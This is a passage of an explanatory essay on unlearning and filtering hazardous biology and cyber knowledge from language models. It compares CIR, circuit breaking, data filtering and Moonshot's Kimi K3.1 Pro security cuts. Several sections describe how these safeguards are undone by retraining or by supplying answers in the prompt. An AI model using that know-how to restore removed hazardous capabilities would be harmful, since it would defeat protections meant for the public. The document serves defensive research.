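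The strongest later result comes from Sondej and Yang, who tested their method, CIR, on Llama 3.1 8B. They think earlier methods fail because those methods mostly break general patterns that dangerous and harmless facts share. Retraining the model on other biology can then repair those patterns, which also restores the dangerous facts.

CIR is meant to leave the shared patterns unchanged. It finds the most common directions in the vectors that enter each MLP and in the gradients passed back to it, and removes them before calculating the weight changes. Those changes should then affect only what is specific to the facts in the forget set. The team stopped unlearning when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model for 100 passes on other facts from the same field.

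After this retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions more than 30 times as much as the best alternative. The ratio is so large partly because the alternative must have lowered accuracy by less than about 3 percentage points, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100. The test was also fairly small, with 112 biology questions and 165 on cybersecurity. Still, the result is the best evidence that unlearning can remove specific hazardous facts instead of only hiding them.

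This result fits the idea that rare specifics are the easiest knowledge to remove. CIR treats anything common to many texts as irrelevant and protects it, so it isn't designed to remove background knowledge or general skills.

### Facts and skills in one score

WMDP includes both questions that require a model to recall a fact and ones that require it to work something out. Li and colleagues describe 2,225 cybersecurity questions, of which 1,090 require a model to interpret low-level code, program functions or network traffic, and 295 are about background knowledge. The biology questions mainly test knowledge, but some cover the practical know-how needed to solve problems in a laboratory.

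A total score can't show which of these a method removed. Suppose a test has equal numbers of fact and skill questions, and a model gets 80% of each right. After unlearning, its total falls to 52.5%. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| What unlearning did | Facts | Skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the facts | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| Removed the skills | 80% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Weakened both | 52.5% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

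Someone worried about rare, specific facts would want the first outcome, but a model that still knew all of those facts would have the same total.

A score close to chance is less ambiguous, because it means the model now does badly on both kinds of question. CUT, for example, brought Zephyr down to 24.9% on cybersecurity. But many of these questions include the material the model has to interpret, so losing a list of facts shouldn't by itself make them impossible. The model may instead have stopped working properly whenever a question looked like cybersecurity. This explanation is hard to test because Zephyr wasn't good at these questions to begin with.

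Repetition also distorts the total score. If ten questions depend on the same fact, removing that fact can lower the score as much as removing ten separate facts. Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP because it has this repetition and includes questions that test skills.

### Is it worth removing rare specifics?

The case for removing rare details is that a model can't easily replace them by reasoning. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, better reasoning didn't come with better recall of arbitrary facts. If a dangerous project requires several exact details, lacking them could be a serious obstacle.

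Removing details is most useful when background knowledge doesn't narrow the options and a failed attempt doesn't show which detail was wrong. For example, a combination lock with five dials and eight positions on each has 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. If general knowledge narrows each dial to two positions, only 2⁵ = 32 combinations are left. If each dial clicks in the right position, someone can solve the dials one at a time in at most 5 × 8 = 40 tries, even without general knowledge.

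The main objection is that a capable model may infer the removed details. Unlearning ordinary facts looks much less effective in tests that count such inferences, but it is unclear how often a strong model could reconstruct a hazardous detail this way. As models get better at reasoning, they may infer more details, so a removal that works for one model may not be enough for its successor.

Another objection is that someone can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be difficult for non-experts but trivial for anyone who could read the abstract. Models trained without such material still did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

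They point out that if a search tool can find the information, people could also find it without the model's help. This is a fair reply if the hard part is finding the information, but it is less reassuring if the hard part is understanding and applying it, because the model's background knowledge and skill could still help. For a closed model, reading from the prompt can even be useful, because a company could remove the details from the model and give approved researchers access to them in a separate database.

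### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning hazardous knowledge by filtering its training data. Deeb and Roger considered it impractical to filter the data and retrain a large model. But filtering the data before training a new model takes much less additional computation. The filters used by O'Brien and colleagues required less than 1% of the computation that training did.

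Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biology words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In another version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final stage and removed only those it classified as relevant, 5.0% of the total. It classified almost half of the flagged documents as harmless. Neither filter noticeably reduced general abilities, although standard tests might not detect the loss of a narrow scientific topic.

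The team compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which modifies a trained model so that its vectors for hazardous text point away from their original direction.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | Low accuracy | Low accuracy |
| After further training on unrelated text | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers quickly |
| After further training on relevant biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Recovers much sooner |
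| Answer included in the prompt | Answers well | Usually still fails |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Answers well | Answers well |

The two methods have complementary weaknesses, and models with both were harder to attack than models with either one alone. But no defense the team tried withstood further training combined with a prompt that contained the answer. The models were also small by current standards, and 10,000 training steps isn't much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training material may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

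Filtering probably works better for rare specifics than for common background, because it is more likely to catch every document that contains them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the relevant documents. If a detail appears in only four documents, the chance that the filter catches all of them is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, assuming its mistakes are independent. If a principle appears in 10,000 documents, about 500 will get through. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

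They also tried replacing the hazardous knowledge with false information, which is closer to knowledge editing. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers that accompany WMDP to include errors, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did little to suppress the knowledge and often raised scores on the biology questions. The rewritten papers may have taught the model enough about the subject to guess better, and because each was rewritten separately, they probably didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs.

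A third approach is to confine hazardous knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. In *gradient routing*, for example, dangerous documents update only a chosen part of the network during training. Deleting that part should then remove what the model learned from them. The approach seems well suited to arbitrary details, which nothing else in the training data teaches. Background knowledge is harder to confine because ordinary documents also teach it to the rest of the network. Dugan and colleagues faced a similar problem when they built their replaceable store of facts.

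After suppressing hazardous knowledge through unlearning, developers can also use distillation, training a new model from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new model learns only from those outputs, so it can't inherit facts that remain hidden in the old weights. Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean supports this, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the work used models of at most 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of retraining. Distillation might also be a weaker defence against inference, because a new model that knows enough general science could still work out structured facts.

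### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of skill

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried leaving out hazardous material on a much larger scale. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training progressed. It traced the improvement to security-related text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Moonshot removed both before release but kept general coding tasks.

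Moonshot also tested a version trained without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Leaving out the security material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still gained 47.7 points over K3, compared with 57.2 without the cuts. By this measure, the cuts prevented only about 17% of the gain.

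That figure may understate the effect, because the 90.5% and 81% scores are for three attempts at each task, which raises every model's chance of success. If K3 also had three attempts, and each attempt had an independent chance of success, the single-attempt success rates would be about 13% for K3, 54% for the uncut version and 43% for the released one. The cuts would then have prevented about 28% of the gain. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are harder than others, but most of the gain remains either way.

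The most likely explanation is that exploiting software flaws depends heavily on general programming ability. The test gives a model the program's source code and a hint, so the model doesn't have to recall much. Practice at reading code, planning and correcting mistakes should help whether the code is for a website or an attack. If so, removing lists of facts about cybersecurity would do little to prevent attacks, and removing programming ability would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

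The result doesn't prove this. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which may have already learned a lot about security. The cuts could also have missed relevant text. To separate these explanations, someone would have to train a model from scratch without security material but with the same general programming practice. The contrast with the biology filter doesn't cleanly compare skills with facts either, because the two experiments used different models and filtered different stages of training.

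Independent tests confirm that the released model is very capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three simulated computer networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. The earlier K3 was clearly behind the best models of its time. In an assessment published by the US standards agency NIST, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

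The benefit of the cuts also depends on which other models are available. Constantin notes that, according to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker could use that model instead, so the cuts mainly keep K3.1 Pro from adding to what open models can already do, which was roughly Moonshot's stated aim.

### What a removal claim should report

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data. None had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. A claim to have removed hazardous knowledge is hard to assess without at least three things:

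- *Results by kind of knowledge.* Specifics, background and skill should have separate scores.
- *Results by frequency.* Specifics that the training data mentions often should be separate from those it rarely mentions. Developers are usually the only ones who can count this, because few of them publish their training data.
- *A comparison with a model that never trained on the material.* This shows what a model can guess or infer without having learned it.

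The invented results below show why the separate scores matter. Each group has 100 questions, and the retraining uses other facts from the same field.

| Questions | Before removal | After removal | After retraining | Never trained on the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare specifics | 60% | 27% | 30% | 26% |
| Frequent specifics | 80% | 35% | 65% | 30% |
| Background | 85% | 78% | 84% | 80% |
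| Skill | 70% | 60% | 69% | 64% |

A developer who reported only the average, a fall in accuracy from 74% to 50%, would miss the differences between types of knowledge. If we use the last column as the guessing rate, the usual correction for guesses leaves about 12% of the original knowledge for rare specifics and 70% for frequent ones. So the removal worked well for rare specifics but mostly hid the frequent ones. The test can't show whether removal worked for background knowledge, because the model that never saw the material scored only 5 points below the original, and with 100 questions, chance alone could produce a difference that small. Skill has a similar problem, with a gap of 6 points.

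Training a second large model just for this comparison would be very expensive. A developer could instead train a pair of smaller models, as O'Brien and colleagues did, although a larger model may infer more than a small one. For rare specifics, a cheaper way to estimate what a model could guess can be to test it on invented control facts of the same kind.

The report should also include the model's scores when the prompt supplies the missing information, and its scores on neighbouring subjects such as virology and computer security. Developers can publish all these scores without revealing the questions, as Li and colleagues did for the 122 questions they considered too sensitive to release.
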